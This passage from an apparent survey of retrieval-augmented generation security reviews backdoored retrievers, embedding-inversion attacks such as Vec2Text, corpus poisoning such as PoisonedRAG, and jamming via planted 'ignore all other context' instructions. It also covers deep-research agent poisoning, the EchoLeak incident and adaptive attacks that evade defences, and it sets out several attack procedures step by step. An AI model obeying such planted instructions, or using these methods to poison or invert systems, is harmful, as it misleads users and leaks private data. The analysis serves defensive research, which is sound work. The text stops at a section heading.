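*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a backdoored retriever for others to install. It also compares earlier attacks by what triggers them. TrojanRAG (2024) links chosen words or meanings to malicious passages. Clop and Teglia (2024) backdoor retrievers so that every question on a chosen topic retrieves one document with hidden instructions for the generator. *DisarmRAG* (2025) describes a retriever altered so that, for particular queries, it promotes instructions that stop the generator from correcting itself. All of these attacks need malicious text in the corpus.

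The attack by Xu and colleagues requires no changes to the corpus. They trained two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, on 27,500 ordinary examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones. The retrievers learned to favour existing passages of low relevance whenever a question contained a trigger, such as the word "author". Each retriever served an agent, a language model that searches repeatedly and writes new queries from what it has found. The team scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100. On HotpotQA, the original E5 retriever gave an F1 of 55.5. The backdoored version gave 54.0 on clean questions and 25.6 when the team added the trigger.

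Because adding a word to a question could itself make the answer worse, the team also compared the two models on 90 questions that already contained "author". F1 fell by 14 to 35 points, depending on the retriever and the dataset. People who ask about a book's author would set off this backdoor without any help from the attacker.

In another version, the retriever learned to return one existing document, an article on Pavia Cathedral. The article ranked in the top three in every search round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions, although the agent kept changing its queries. A third version made the agent keep searching. At its strongest setting, it increased the number of searches by 78 to 88% and the time to an answer by 80 to 126%.

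An attacker who tampers with the encoder can hide evidence and waste computing time, but must also alter the corpus to make the generator read a false statement that isn't already there.

Further training by the user didn't remove the backdoor. After five epochs (complete passes) over clean training data, E5's F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions was 25.5, almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues also show that an attacker can process a model before release so that common backdoor detectors are less likely to flag it.

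### What a download reveals about a model's origin

An operator who downloads an encoder can usually see who uploaded it, how often others have downloaded it and how it scores on benchmarks. None of this would reveal a backdoor that does not affect the results for ordinary questions. *DisarmRAG* points out that an attacker can promote a poisoned retriever through the same community visibility that leads developers to adopt a good one.

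Safetensors, a widely used file format for model weights, prevents a model file from running hidden code on the user's computer, but it does not protect against weights that someone has trained to misbehave. A checksum can confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but it does not protect against a dishonest publisher. An operator would need the training data, or a test that happened to include the trigger, to rule out a backdoor like Long and colleagues'.

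A model also comes with other files, which an attacker can alter without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack on generators in which the attacker downloads an open model, changes the template that formats conversations, and republishes the package. Encoders don't normally use chat templates, but they come with a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens and gives each one an ID number.

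There is little research on tampered tokenizers in dense retrieval. *Deep Learning Based Dense Retrieval* (Zhong, Wu and Honda, 2024), a student project, set out to test "poisoned" tokenizers by adding a random number from 0 to 9 to some of each query's token IDs. In one query, "double cheeseburger" became "assembly sometimeburger". With 20% of tokens altered, DPR's average accuracy at rank one fell from 0.52 to 0.29, and ANCE's from 0.77 to 0.60. These figures show, unsurprisingly, that retrievers need correct tokens, but random noise is a poor model of a malicious tokenizer, which would change selected words and leave the rest alone.

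*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) comes closer to describing a deliberate attack. It shows that when developers transplant the vocabulary of one language model into another, they can carry over a token that an attacker controls. In one example, the resulting model gave a good answer and added a tag that the attacker could use to recognise it. The experiment concerns generators, so it only suggests what someone might do to an encoder.

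The evidence that retriever backdoors are a practical danger comes from researchers' demonstrations on their own models. Xu and colleagues call the supply chain "already exploitable in practice", which is fair since anyone can publish a model, but they cite no backdoored retriever found in public use. As far as anyone knows, Assumption 4 therefore holds for most systems, but operators have few ways to check it.

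### Recovering text from its vector

Assumption 5, that stored vectors disclose nothing about their texts, fails under conditions that are easier to meet. An embedding has ample room to encode its text. DPR's 768 numbers take up 24,576 bits at four bytes each, while a text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 needs fewer than 500 bits. Experiments are needed to determine whether the encoder preserves enough detail to reconstruct the text.

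Earlier attacks trained a model to write the text from the vector in a single pass. Morris and colleagues' Vec2Text, from 2023, corrects its guess repeatedly, which *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) identifies as the main difference. It works as follows:

1. A small network turns the stolen vector into a form that a language model can read, and the model writes a first guess at the text.
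2. The attacker runs the guess through the same encoder that produced the stolen vector.
3. A second language model receives the stolen vector, the guess and the guess's own vector, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two vectors stop getting closer.

The attacker needs the stolen vectors, the name of the encoder and the ability to run it on other texts, but not its weights. Anyone can send millions of texts to a commercial embedding service and train both models on the vectors it returns.

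In its best setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered many patients' names from the vectors of clinical notes. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) tested the released model on 1,000 passages from Natural Questions and recovered 75.8% exactly. They also found that the original team had left out the last layer of the encoder, GTR-base. Restoring it improved retrieval considerably but made little difference to the attack.

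DPR was harder to invert than GTR-base. Zhuang and colleagues trained their own versions of DPR and recovered 31.9% of passages exactly from the standard one. This rose to 48.0% when they averaged all token vectors instead of using only the first token's vector, and switched to cosine similarity. Most of the increase came from the averaging, which probably preserves more information about individual words. Top-20 retrieval accuracy was about 80% either way, so an operator could choose the less revealing standard design without reducing search quality. That design still reveals a lot, since the reconstructed passages shared most of their words with the originals, with an average overlap score of 0.875 out of 1.

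### Newer encoders and newer attacks

Commercial encoders have changed since 2023. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, and counted a match if the wording was identical apart from capitalization and leading or trailing spaces.

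| Exact matches, % | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These rates are far below 92%, but they don't show that newer encoders are safer. GTR-base had the lowest rate here, although Zhuang and colleagues had recovered about three quarters of their passages from it. Elaasar and Lopes ran a weaker attack, with at most five corrections and one candidate text at a time, while Zhuang and colleagues used 50 corrections and four candidates. The training and test texts also differed. A more determined attacker would probably recover more from the commercial encoders too.

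The 47.4% also needs careful interpretation because the texts are short requests about health. Many may follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…", and a language model can partly guess such wording. The study includes no patient records and does not measure how often the attack recovers names or numbers. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five GPUs, and an attacker can then use it on any collection of vectors from that encoder.

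Other recent attacks require less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs only a small number of leaked vectors and access to the victim's encoder. The attacker trains a text generator on vectors from their own encoder, then learns a matrix that converts the victim's vectors to match them. Zero2Text (2026) needs no training or leaked examples. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker submits them to the victim's encoder to find which produce vectors closest to the target. All the attacks in the comparison require either access to the encoder or a set of texts with their vectors.

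### Disguising the vectors

An operator can change the stored vectors without changing the search results. Zhuang and colleagues propose a secret transformation for each user, and report that it stops reconstruction completely without making search worse. A rotation illustrates how this is possible. Rotating every two-dimensional vector by 90 degrees changes (x, y) to (−y, x). The question (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the passage (0.95, 0.31) becomes (−0.31, 0.95). Their dot product is still 0.95, but an attack trained on the original vectors would misread both.

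An attacker who knows some of the texts can fairly easily undo a secret rotation. If the attacker also has the encoder, each known text gives a pair of vectors, one before the rotation and one after. In a 768-dimensional space, 768 linearly independent pairs are enough to calculate the rotation exactly. An attacker who can add documents to the corpus and later steals the vectors could obtain these pairs by planting known texts, provided they can tell which vectors belong to those texts. Rotation protects best where outsiders can neither write to the corpus nor guess what is in it.

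Another common proposal is to add random noise to the embeddings. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each number barely affects search but severely disrupts ordinary Vec2Text. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked whether this defense also works against an attacker who expects the noise. They assumed that the encoder adds fresh noise to every vector it returns, so the attacker never sees a clean one.

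Vec2Text then has to compare two noisy vectors, the stolen one and that of its own guess. For 768 dimensions, the noise in their difference has a typical length of

√2 · 0.01 · √768 ≈ 0.39

As the guess improves, the real difference between the two vectors shrinks until the noise outweighs it, and further corrections respond mostly to the noise. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to remove noise from both vectors before comparing them. They trained it on noisy vectors alone, using a statistical formula that estimates the remaining error from the known noise level. An attacker who doesn't know the noise level can submit the same text repeatedly and measure how much the vectors vary. Ten submissions would give an estimate accurate to within about 1%.

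The table shows BLEU, which measures how well word sequences match the original, from 0 to 1.

| BLEU | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, ordinary Vec2Text | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Noise, Vec2Text trained without noise | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Noise, Vec2Text trained with noise | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Noise, with noise removal | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Noise removal restored more than 70% of the attack's noise-free score. Doubling the noise lowered GTR-base's score only to 0.40. Both encoders are open models, so a real attacker could also run them without noise and train on pairs of clean and noisy vectors, which should make the task easier than in this test.

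*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports a better result for the defender. Its encoder produces one noisy vector for every four tokens, and an inversion attack without special training recovered no meaningful wording. But that attack was not designed to remove noise, and ordinary Vec2Text had also seemed ineffective against noisy vectors until Wang and colleagues adapted it.

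Length may protect some texts better than either method. Most of these experiments use texts of about 32 tokens or fewer, while a DPR passage has 100 words. On news articles averaging 61 tokens, Wang and colleagues reached a BLEU score of only 0.10 even without noise, partly because the attack's output was limited to 32 tokens. Indexing small chunks to make search more precise also makes the stored vectors easier to invert.

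### Using inversion to poison a corpus

An attacker can also use Vec2Text to generate adversarial passages. The inversion model can generate a text to match the mean vector of a group of queries without a word-by-word search. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights and can produce many passages quickly once the inversion model is trained.

Zhuang, Koopman and Zuccon (2024), in *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?*, found that such passages can reach the top ranks "under certain conditions". One difficulty is finding a text whose vector is close enough to the mean, which also limited the attack on Arctic in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. Still, the method weakens the protection that operators might expect from a commercial encoder's hidden weights. An attacker with only a customer account can train an inversion model, then use it to recover text from stolen vectors and to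 write passages for the corpus.

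## From a poisoned ranking to a wrong answer

A planted passage in the search results does no harm if the generator ignores it. Assumption 6, that bad passages in the prompt have little effect on the answer, therefore needs its own test, which separates two quantities:

share of answers changed = retrieval rate × follow rate

The retrieval rate is the share of questions for which a planted passage reaches the prompt. The studies of corpus poisoning call this the attack success rate. The follow rate is the share of those questions for which the passage changes the answer. If a retriever returns a planted passage for 80% of questions about a product, and the generator repeats the passage's claim in a quarter of those cases, the attack changes 20% of the answers. Halving either rate would cut this to 10%.

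The retrieval rate depends on the retriever and the corpus. The follow rate depends on the generator and the other passages in the prompt, so the retriever affects it too.

### A test on a chat application

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured both steps on OpenWebUI, a chat application that uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default. They loaded the seven Harry Potter novels as the corpus and kept the default settings, so the retriever passed three passages to the generator, which was GPT-4o-mini. They scattered ten adversarial passages through the first book, each containing a hostile message about Harry Potter and a string of optimised words. They had made these passages from MS MARCO queries, without using the novels or the test questions. The application's chunking often merged a planted passage with text from the novel.

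GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about how the books present Harry. At least one adversarial passage reached the prompt for 13 of them (65%), and seven answers (35%) became negative about him. If the adversarial passages caused all seven changes, the follow rate was 7/13, or about 54%. Without the optimised words, the same message reached the prompt for one question (5%) and changed no answers.

The optimisation clearly raised the retrieval rate. The test cannot show whether it also affected the follow rate, because the plain message reached the generator only once. Thirteen cases are also too few to estimate the follow rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 77%. The test covers one subject and one generator, and GPT-4 judged the sentiment of the answers, with manual checks. Some characters in the novels dislike Harry, so the generator may have produced a negative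 answer more readily than it would a false date. The novels also contain far fewer competing passages than MS MARCO, which probably explains why MiniLM did so badly in this test after resisting most attacks on MS MARCO.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attack on the whole system, also separates retrieval from generation. A malicious text must meet a retrieval condition (the retriever returns it for the target question) and a generation condition (the generator produces the attacker's answer when given the text). The gibberish that Zhong and colleagues optimised met only the retrieval condition.

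The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". A language model then writes about 30 words that support the answer, such as a short news item about Cook leaving Apple. The attacker tests whether a language model that reads only this text gives the false answer, and asks for a new text if it does not. Two or three attempts are usually enough. The attacker then puts the question in front of the text so that the system retrieves it. This version of the attack requires no access to the system's retriever or generator.

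Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per question among the 2.68 million passages of their Natural Questions corpus. Contriever retrieved five passages for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 generated the answer. They compared PoisonedRAG with simpler attacks that also planted five texts per question.

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved passages that were planted, % | Questions answered as the attacker wanted, % |
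|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100 | 3 |
| Optimised gibberish (Zhong and colleagues' method) | 99 | 1 |
| The false text alone | 48 | 69 |
| The question followed by the false text | 96 | 97 |

The gibberish filled the prompt but changed almost nothing, so a high retrieval rate alone is little evidence that an attack causes wrong answers. The 97% also needs careful interpretation, because on average 4.8 of the five passages in the prompt were the attacker's, and PaLM 2 rarely had to choose between a true passage and a false one. The experiment shows that a generator will answer from false text when the prompt contains little else, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when the sources disagree.

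### The same attacks on newer generators

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks under the same conditions, using Contriever, five retrieved passages and GPT-4o-mini. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer for 62% of questions, compared with 97% in the original PoisonedRAG study. Planted texts made up 96% of the retrieved passages in both studies, so the whole decline came from the model giving the attacker's answer less often when planted texts were retrieved.

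The team attributes the decline to the change of generator, but that may not fully explain it. The original study also reported 97% with GPT-4, and the two studies used different questions and marked the answers differently.

The benchmark also tested the effect of adding passages with the correct answer to each dataset in two steps, a medium and a large expansion. Each cell below gives the share of retrieved passages that were planted, then the share of questions on which the attack succeeded.

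| Natural Questions, % (planted passages / successful attacks) | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 96 / 62 | 48 / 11 | 19 / 3 |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 91 / 94 | 20 / 16 | 8 / 8 |
| CorruptRAG, one variant | 95 / 88 | 40 / 50 | 17 / 20 |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 75 / 85 | 6 / 3 | 2 / 2 |

These figures limit the possible range of PoisonedRAG's follow rate. Because the prompt holds five passages, a planted share of 96% means at least 96% of questions had a planted passage in the prompt. The follow rate on the original corpus was therefore between 62% and 65%. After the medium expansion, at least 48% of questions still had a planted passage in the prompt, but 11% of answers changed, so the follow rate was at most 11/48, or 23%. GPT-4o-mini mostly did not follow the false texts when the retriever also supplied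 true ones.

The planted instruction to refuse failed for a different reason. The added passages mainly kept it out of the prompt, since it made up only 6% of the retrieved passages after the medium expansion.

CorruptRAG held up best in the benchmark, where it still changed half of the answers after the medium expansion. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced it for an attacker who can plant only one text per question, so the text has to be as persuasive as possible.

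How much the expansions should reassure an operator depends on the corpus. In the original Natural Questions corpus, most questions have only one correct passage in the top five. Thousands of web pages may give a famous date, but a company's refund policy may be in only one document.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the attacks on the original corpus with ten generators, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 54% of questions with GPT-4o, 56% with Claude, 69% with DeepSeek-R1 and 76% with Gemini. The planted instruction to give a false answer succeeded 65% of the time with Claude and 83 to 94% of the time with the other generators. This last result supports the team's claim that Claude resisted the attacks markedly better than the others, but Claude did slightly worse than GPT-4o against PoisonedRAG, and CorruptRAG succeeded with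 Claude for 79% of questions.

All ten models had been released by spring 2025. Newer models may well do better, but published tests lag behind new releases. An attack study from July 2026 still used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025.

### Longer prompts and rerankers

Modern generators can read far more than five passages. In the benchmark, raising the number from five to 30 on the original Natural Questions corpus left most attacks about as effective, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. An attacker therefore does not need planted texts to make up most of the prompt. On the expanded corpora, longer prompts included more planted texts but also more correct ones, and most attacks did not become more effective. CorruptRAG again did better than the others, and became more effective with longer prompts on the medium expansion.

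A reranker adds a third step, since a planted passage has to score well with a second model before it reaches the prompt. Gibberish optimised against an encoder could easily fail there, because it wasn't optimised against the reranker. PoisonedRAG's texts seem more likely to survive, because they open with the user's question and then answer it directly, and rerankers are trained to score text that answers the question highly. This is a prediction from how rerankers work, not a measured result. Attackers can also target rerankers directly, and Ben-Tov and Sharif cite four earlier studies that did.

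### Refusals and obeyed instructions

A planted passage can make the generator give a false answer, refuse to answer, or carry out an instruction.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, use the term "jamming" for attacks that cause a system to refuse to answer. A business might use one to stop an assistant from summarising its bad reviews. A refusal is harder to notice than a false answer, because generators often decline to answer and a refusal contains no claim for the user to check.

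The attacker plants one "blocker" document that starts with the target question. The rest is 50 tokens, which the attacker chooses by trial and error:

1. Replace one token of the document with each of 32 random alternatives.
2. Put each version into the corpus, ask the system the question and record the response.
3. Keep the version whose response is most similar to a chosen refusal, such as "I don't know", and repeat.

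The retriever returned the blocker for more than 97% of target questions and never for any other question in the test. The generator then received the blocker along with four ordinary documents. It stopped answering 28 to 73% of the questions it had answered before, depending on the generator, the dataset and the wording of the chosen refusal. Since the retrieval rate was close to 100%, these figures are nearly the same as the follow rate.

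Finding a single blocker took 160 rounds of search on average, with over 5,000 questions to the system and as many edits to the corpus, which most operators would notice. Blockers made for one small model worked on another in at most 19% of cases. In a test with only ten questions, blockers optimised directly against GPT-4o jammed one.

A method that took much less effort often worked just as well. Shafran and colleagues wrote a document that told the generator to ignore all other context and reply that it did not know. This jammed up to 90% of questions on Natural Questions, though it works only on generators that obey instructions in retrieved text. They also found that models with higher scores on a safety benchmark were more vulnerable to jamming. They suggest that the safety score partly reflects a readiness to refuse, which jamming exploits.

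Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a language model will later read. Shafran and colleagues define the term broadly, so that it covers all poisoning of retrieved text. A narrower definition, covering only text that the model obeys as a command, is more useful here because commands and false statements cause different problems. A false statement can affect only answers to which it seems relevant, while a command can concern anything the system can do, including searching private files or sending a message. In principle, a developer can train a generator to ignore every command in a retrieved passage, but training it to ignore every statement there would make retrieval pointless.

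In the benchmark's tests on the original Natural Questions corpus, the generators gave the false answer 94% of the time when the planted text instructed them to, and 62% of the time when the planted text was PoisonedRAG's false text.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works and warns against ranking attacks by their headline success rates, because the attackers' access, budgets and goals differ between studies.

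### Agents that search repeatedly

A deep-research agent splits a question into subtasks, searches the web for each, and combines the results into a report. Running many searches gives a planted page more chances to appear, even if the other results may dilute its influence. If each of ten independent searches had a 10% chance of returning the page, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

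In practice, the searches are not independent. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages that anyone can write to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17 to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

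An attacker can therefore add a sentence to a page that already ranks instead of getting a new page to rank. The researchers simulated this by changing the search results before they reached the agent, which left the live web untouched. In one case, they added a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the snippet of a Reddit post about food in Austin. The agent's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the post.

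When as few as 13 words were added to one page, the agent received the added text in 57 to 76% of runs. The paper also gives a range of 38 to 51%, which the abstract describes as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but the introduction describes as the share that mention the promoted name once the agent has received the text. If the introduction is right, the attack changed between 22% (0.57 × 0.38) and 39% (0.76 × 0.51) of all reports. In a separate test with 460 questions about dietary supplements, poisoning one page made agents recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

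Planted text can also change what an agent searches for. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of five documents that build up one false argument, each taking the previous one's conclusion as its premise. If the agent reads some of them before planning its work, it may add a subtask on the attacker's theme. The search for that subtask is then more likely to favour the other planted documents.

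The team scored 30 claims from each report, counting a claim as infected if it matched one in the planted documents. Weights range from 4 for a plain fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole subject, with causal claims at 7. The score is the infected claims' share of the total weight. For example, a report with 20 factual and ten causal claims has a total weight of 150, so if three of the factual claims and four of the causal ones are infected, it scores (12 + 28)/150, or about 27%. Across 25 questions, the average score with five planted documents was 26.4%. It was highest for forecasts of trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%), perhaps because a comparison leaves less room for an invented causal story.

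With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13 and 16% as the agent searched more deeply. The infected claims in reports from shallow searches openly repeated the attacker's framing, while those from deeper searches stated the same ideas as plain facts, which would make the slant harder for a reader to recognise.

Two features of the test probably make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The researchers added the planted documents to the candidates for every subtask, so the attacker did not have to get a search engine to find them, though the documents still had to outscore real pages in a mix of BM25 and embedding similarity. The planted documents also begin from uncontroversial premises, so some of the matching claims may be true.

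Some designs reduced the risk in the 2025 benchmark. Attacks were much less effective against FLARE, a system that skips retrieval when it appears unnecessary. They were also less effective in conversations where the system rewrote each question before searching. Rewriting is not dependable, though. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a later attack, InceptionRAG, whose documents the retriever still returned after the question was rewritten.

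### Incidents in deployed products

The best-known case of a model obeying instructions in retrieved text is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with instructions for the model. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retriever could add the email to the prompt, and the model could then leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

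EchoLeak did involve the ranking, because the email had to be retrieved before it could do harm. The researchers improved its chances by having it touch on many subjects an employee might ask about. They did not need to optimise gibberish against Copilot's encoder.

Other incidents depended less on manipulating the ranking. Nobody tried to promote the Reddit joke about glue, and Thomas Germain's hot-dog page had no competition. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov report that after an early version of their paper became public, several online communities, including a forum about medical supplements, said they had been targeted with content meant to manipulate chatbots' answers, and changed their moderation. Content posted on a forum benefits from the forum's existing rank. None of these cases depended on a passage optimised against an encoder.

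### Do better generators make retriever security less important?

There is a good argument that better generators reduce the need to harden the retriever. The share of answers changed is the retrieval rate multiplied by the follow rate, so if the follow rate falls close to zero, the retrieval rate hardly matters. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, already resisted most of PoisonedRAG's false texts when it also had correct passages. Larger models know more and can check a doubtful claim with another search. Developers can also train them to disregard commands in retrieved text, and Claude's lower figure for planted instructions suggests that models can improve on this. A better generator would help against every kind of bad passage, including jokes, outdated pages and comments on popular threads, which a retriever hardened against optimised gibberish would not stop. The incidents so far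 suggest that attackers rarely need gibberish.

The argument is strongest for facts that many sources state and much weaker where the generator has nothing to compare a passage with. No web page states that Sol Azteca doesn't exist, and a model's training data contains nothing about a company's new refund policy. The generator must then rely on the passage or decline to answer, and a generator that often declines is less useful and easier to jam.

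The argument also depends on the retriever. GPT-4o-mini resisted the false texts in the expanded corpora because the retriever also returned correct passages. When planted texts filled 96% of the prompt, it usually gave the attacker's answer. Even a generator that recognised all of them as false would have had almost no other retrieved text to use.

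## Defences against an attacker who knows them

Operators can defend every part of the system, from the corpus to the generator. Each defence replaces one of the six assumptions with a check or a design change. For example, a filter for strange text replaces the assumption that nobody writes text to influence what the retriever returns.

In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows about a defence redesigns the attack to get around it. A defence tested only against older attacks may look much stronger than it is. In their survey of RAG security, Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested against adaptive attacks.

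Whether an attack succeeds can depend on what the attacker knows. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tried to plant documents in a network security vendor's collection of 156,777 documents. Documents optimised for other collections never succeeded, while those optimised with the embedding model this collection used ranked first or second. The test covered only three scenarios.

### Filters for strange or overlong passages

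Optimised passages usually read like gibberish, so an operator can try to remove them with a filter for high perplexity before they enter the index. If a language model gives token i the probability pᵢ after reading the tokens before it, then for a text of n tokens

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

A text whose tokens all have a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Thornton gives 20 to 40 as typical for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation, measured with the small language model GPT-2.

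Ben-Tov and Sharif set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so that the filter removed no genuine text. With E5 as the retriever, this stopped the basic GASLITE attack. They then tried three variants of the attack:

- adding GPT-2's perplexity to the objective, so that the program also searches for fluent text;
- picking replacement tokens only from the 1% that GPT-2 considers most likely;
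- cutting the optimised part of each passage from 100 tokens to ten.

All three kept most of their success after filtering. The short version works because perplexity is an average over the whole passage. Suppose the attacker's message has 50 ordinary tokens, each with probability 1/20, and each optimised token has probability 1/10,000. With 100 optimised tokens, the passage's perplexity is about 1,260. With ten, it is about 56, which is normal for technical documentation.

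A stricter threshold would catch more of these passages but also remove genuine ones. A threshold that discarded the strangest 1% of MS MARCO would remove about 88,000 passages, probably including many with part numbers or unusual names.

Other malicious passages are hard to separate from ordinary ones at any threshold. Long and colleagues used GPT-2 to score 210,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages and 100 passages with planted grammar errors. The two groups' scores were hard to tell apart, whereas ten passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method stood out clearly. PoisonedRAG's false texts should be even harder to catch, because a language model writes them as ordinary prose.

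A second filter removes passages whose vectors are unusually long, since attacks on dot-product retrievers often get their high scores from length. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it on Contriever-MS, again with a threshold that kept every genuine passage. The filter stopped basic GASLITE. They then added a penalty for long vectors to the attack's objective, and ten passages per subject still reached the top ten for 9.6% of unseen queries, compared with about 0% for earlier attacks.

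Ben-Tov and Sharif count this as evading the defence, but the filter still blocked most of the attack. Without it, ten GASLITE passages had reached the top ten for nearly all queries on the same retriever. As they expect, a better search might find passages that are both short in vector length and close to the queries. The filter doesn't protect cosine retrievers, but operators of dot-product retrievers have little reason to leave it out, because the system has already computed the vectors and checking their length adds little computation.

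### Combining BM25 with dense scores

A hybrid retriever weakens the dependence on assumption 1, that vector similarity tracks relevance, because a passage also has to share words with the query. Optimised gibberish had no effect on BM25 alone. Thornton combined the two scores as

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b

where v is the dense score and b the BM25 score. For each query, the system first rescales both so that they run from 0 to 1.

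Suppose a planted passage has v = 1.0 and b = 0.1, and the best genuine passage has v = 0.8 and b = 0.9. A purely dense retriever (α = 1) ranks the planted passage first. With α = 0.5, the genuine passage ranks first, with a score of 0.85 against 0.55. An attacker who knows about the hybrid can add more of the query's words to the planted passage. If that raises its b to 0.9 and lowers its v to 0.9, it scores 0.90 and ranks first again.

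Thornton's attack used pairs of documents on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. One document is mostly legitimate and leads towards the other, which contains harmful instructions. An attack succeeded if both appeared in the top five. With dense retrieval alone, 19 of 50 attacks succeeded (38%). With the hybrid, none did at any of the three values of α, though zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Adding keywords to the documents failed in all 25 configurations Thornton tried.

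The attack did much better when Thornton optimised the documents for both scores together, succeeding between 20 and 44% of the time, depending on α. Thornton concludes that the hybrid still makes attacks significantly harder than dense retrieval does. This conclusion isn't established, because the top of that range exceeds the original 38%. Thornton also ran this adaptive test on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where a planted document has fewer competitors, so the two results are not directly comparable.

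The hybrid gave no protection on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles. Both documents reached the results in all 25 attacks, at every value of α. Thornton nevertheless reports an overall attack success rate of 0%, because the documents also appeared for harmless questions. This would make them easier to discover, which matters only to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

An attacker who knows the query can manipulate BM25's rankings without any optimisation. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) attributes most of the damage to BM25's results to the query text in the planted passages, and reports that text appended to the query could also shift a hybrid retriever's rankings. For BGE-small, a compact dense encoder, planting the query alone gave 100% exposure on both datasets. These tests measured rankings, not final answers.

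Hybrid retrieval is still worth using for its accuracy, and operators who already use it get some protection against indiscriminate gibberish without further changes.

Some newer defences examine where a passage's score comes from. If a passage ranks highly because of a few optimised tokens, its score should fall sharply without them. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents defences that divide passages into parts or mask some of their text. *ProGRank* (2026) leaves the text unchanged and reranks the results using signals from the retriever's gradients. Both approaches would probably be worse at catching a fluent false answer that stays on the subject throughout, because no small part of it accounts for the score.

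### Rewriting queries and retraining encoders

Paraphrasing queries offers some protection when assumption 4 fails and the encoder has a backdoor. If the trigger is a grammar error, a language model that rewrites the question will usually correct it. In a small test, rewriting almost eliminated the attack by Long and colleagues, who warn that a paraphrase may change the question's meaning and so lead to the wrong passages. Automatic paraphrases did lower retrieval scores in the 2026 comparison by Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues. Rewriting also adds a call to a language model before each search.

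An attacker who expects paraphrasing can choose a trigger that survives it. A rewritten question about who wrote a book may well keep the word "author", one of the triggers in *Backdoor in the Loop*. Paraphrasing should also do little against GASLITE, which already works on wordings the attacker has never seen.

Researchers have tested hybrids and paraphrasing in some detail, but two ideas for changing the encoder remain largely proposals. One is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial passages and adds them to the training data as negatives. Li, Lupart and colleagues suggest this because their attack produces passages quickly, but they describe their experiments with adversarial training as limited.

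Even at about two minutes per passage, generating one adversarial negative for each of DPR's 58,880 Natural Questions training examples would take a single GPU around 82 days. The developer might also have to repeat the work as training changes the encoder. Adversarial passages rarely transfer between models, so an encoder that has learned to reject passages made against its earlier version may still be vulnerable to new ones.

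The other proposal is to train encoders whose vectors spread more evenly in all directions. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest it because retrievers with crowded vectors tended to be easier to attack. They cite work in which crowding seemed unrelated to ordinary performance, so the change might not reduce accuracy much. But they did not train such an encoder. When Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues spread out the vectors of a small Qwen3 model, it became no more robust to changes in wording.

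### Answering from each passage separately

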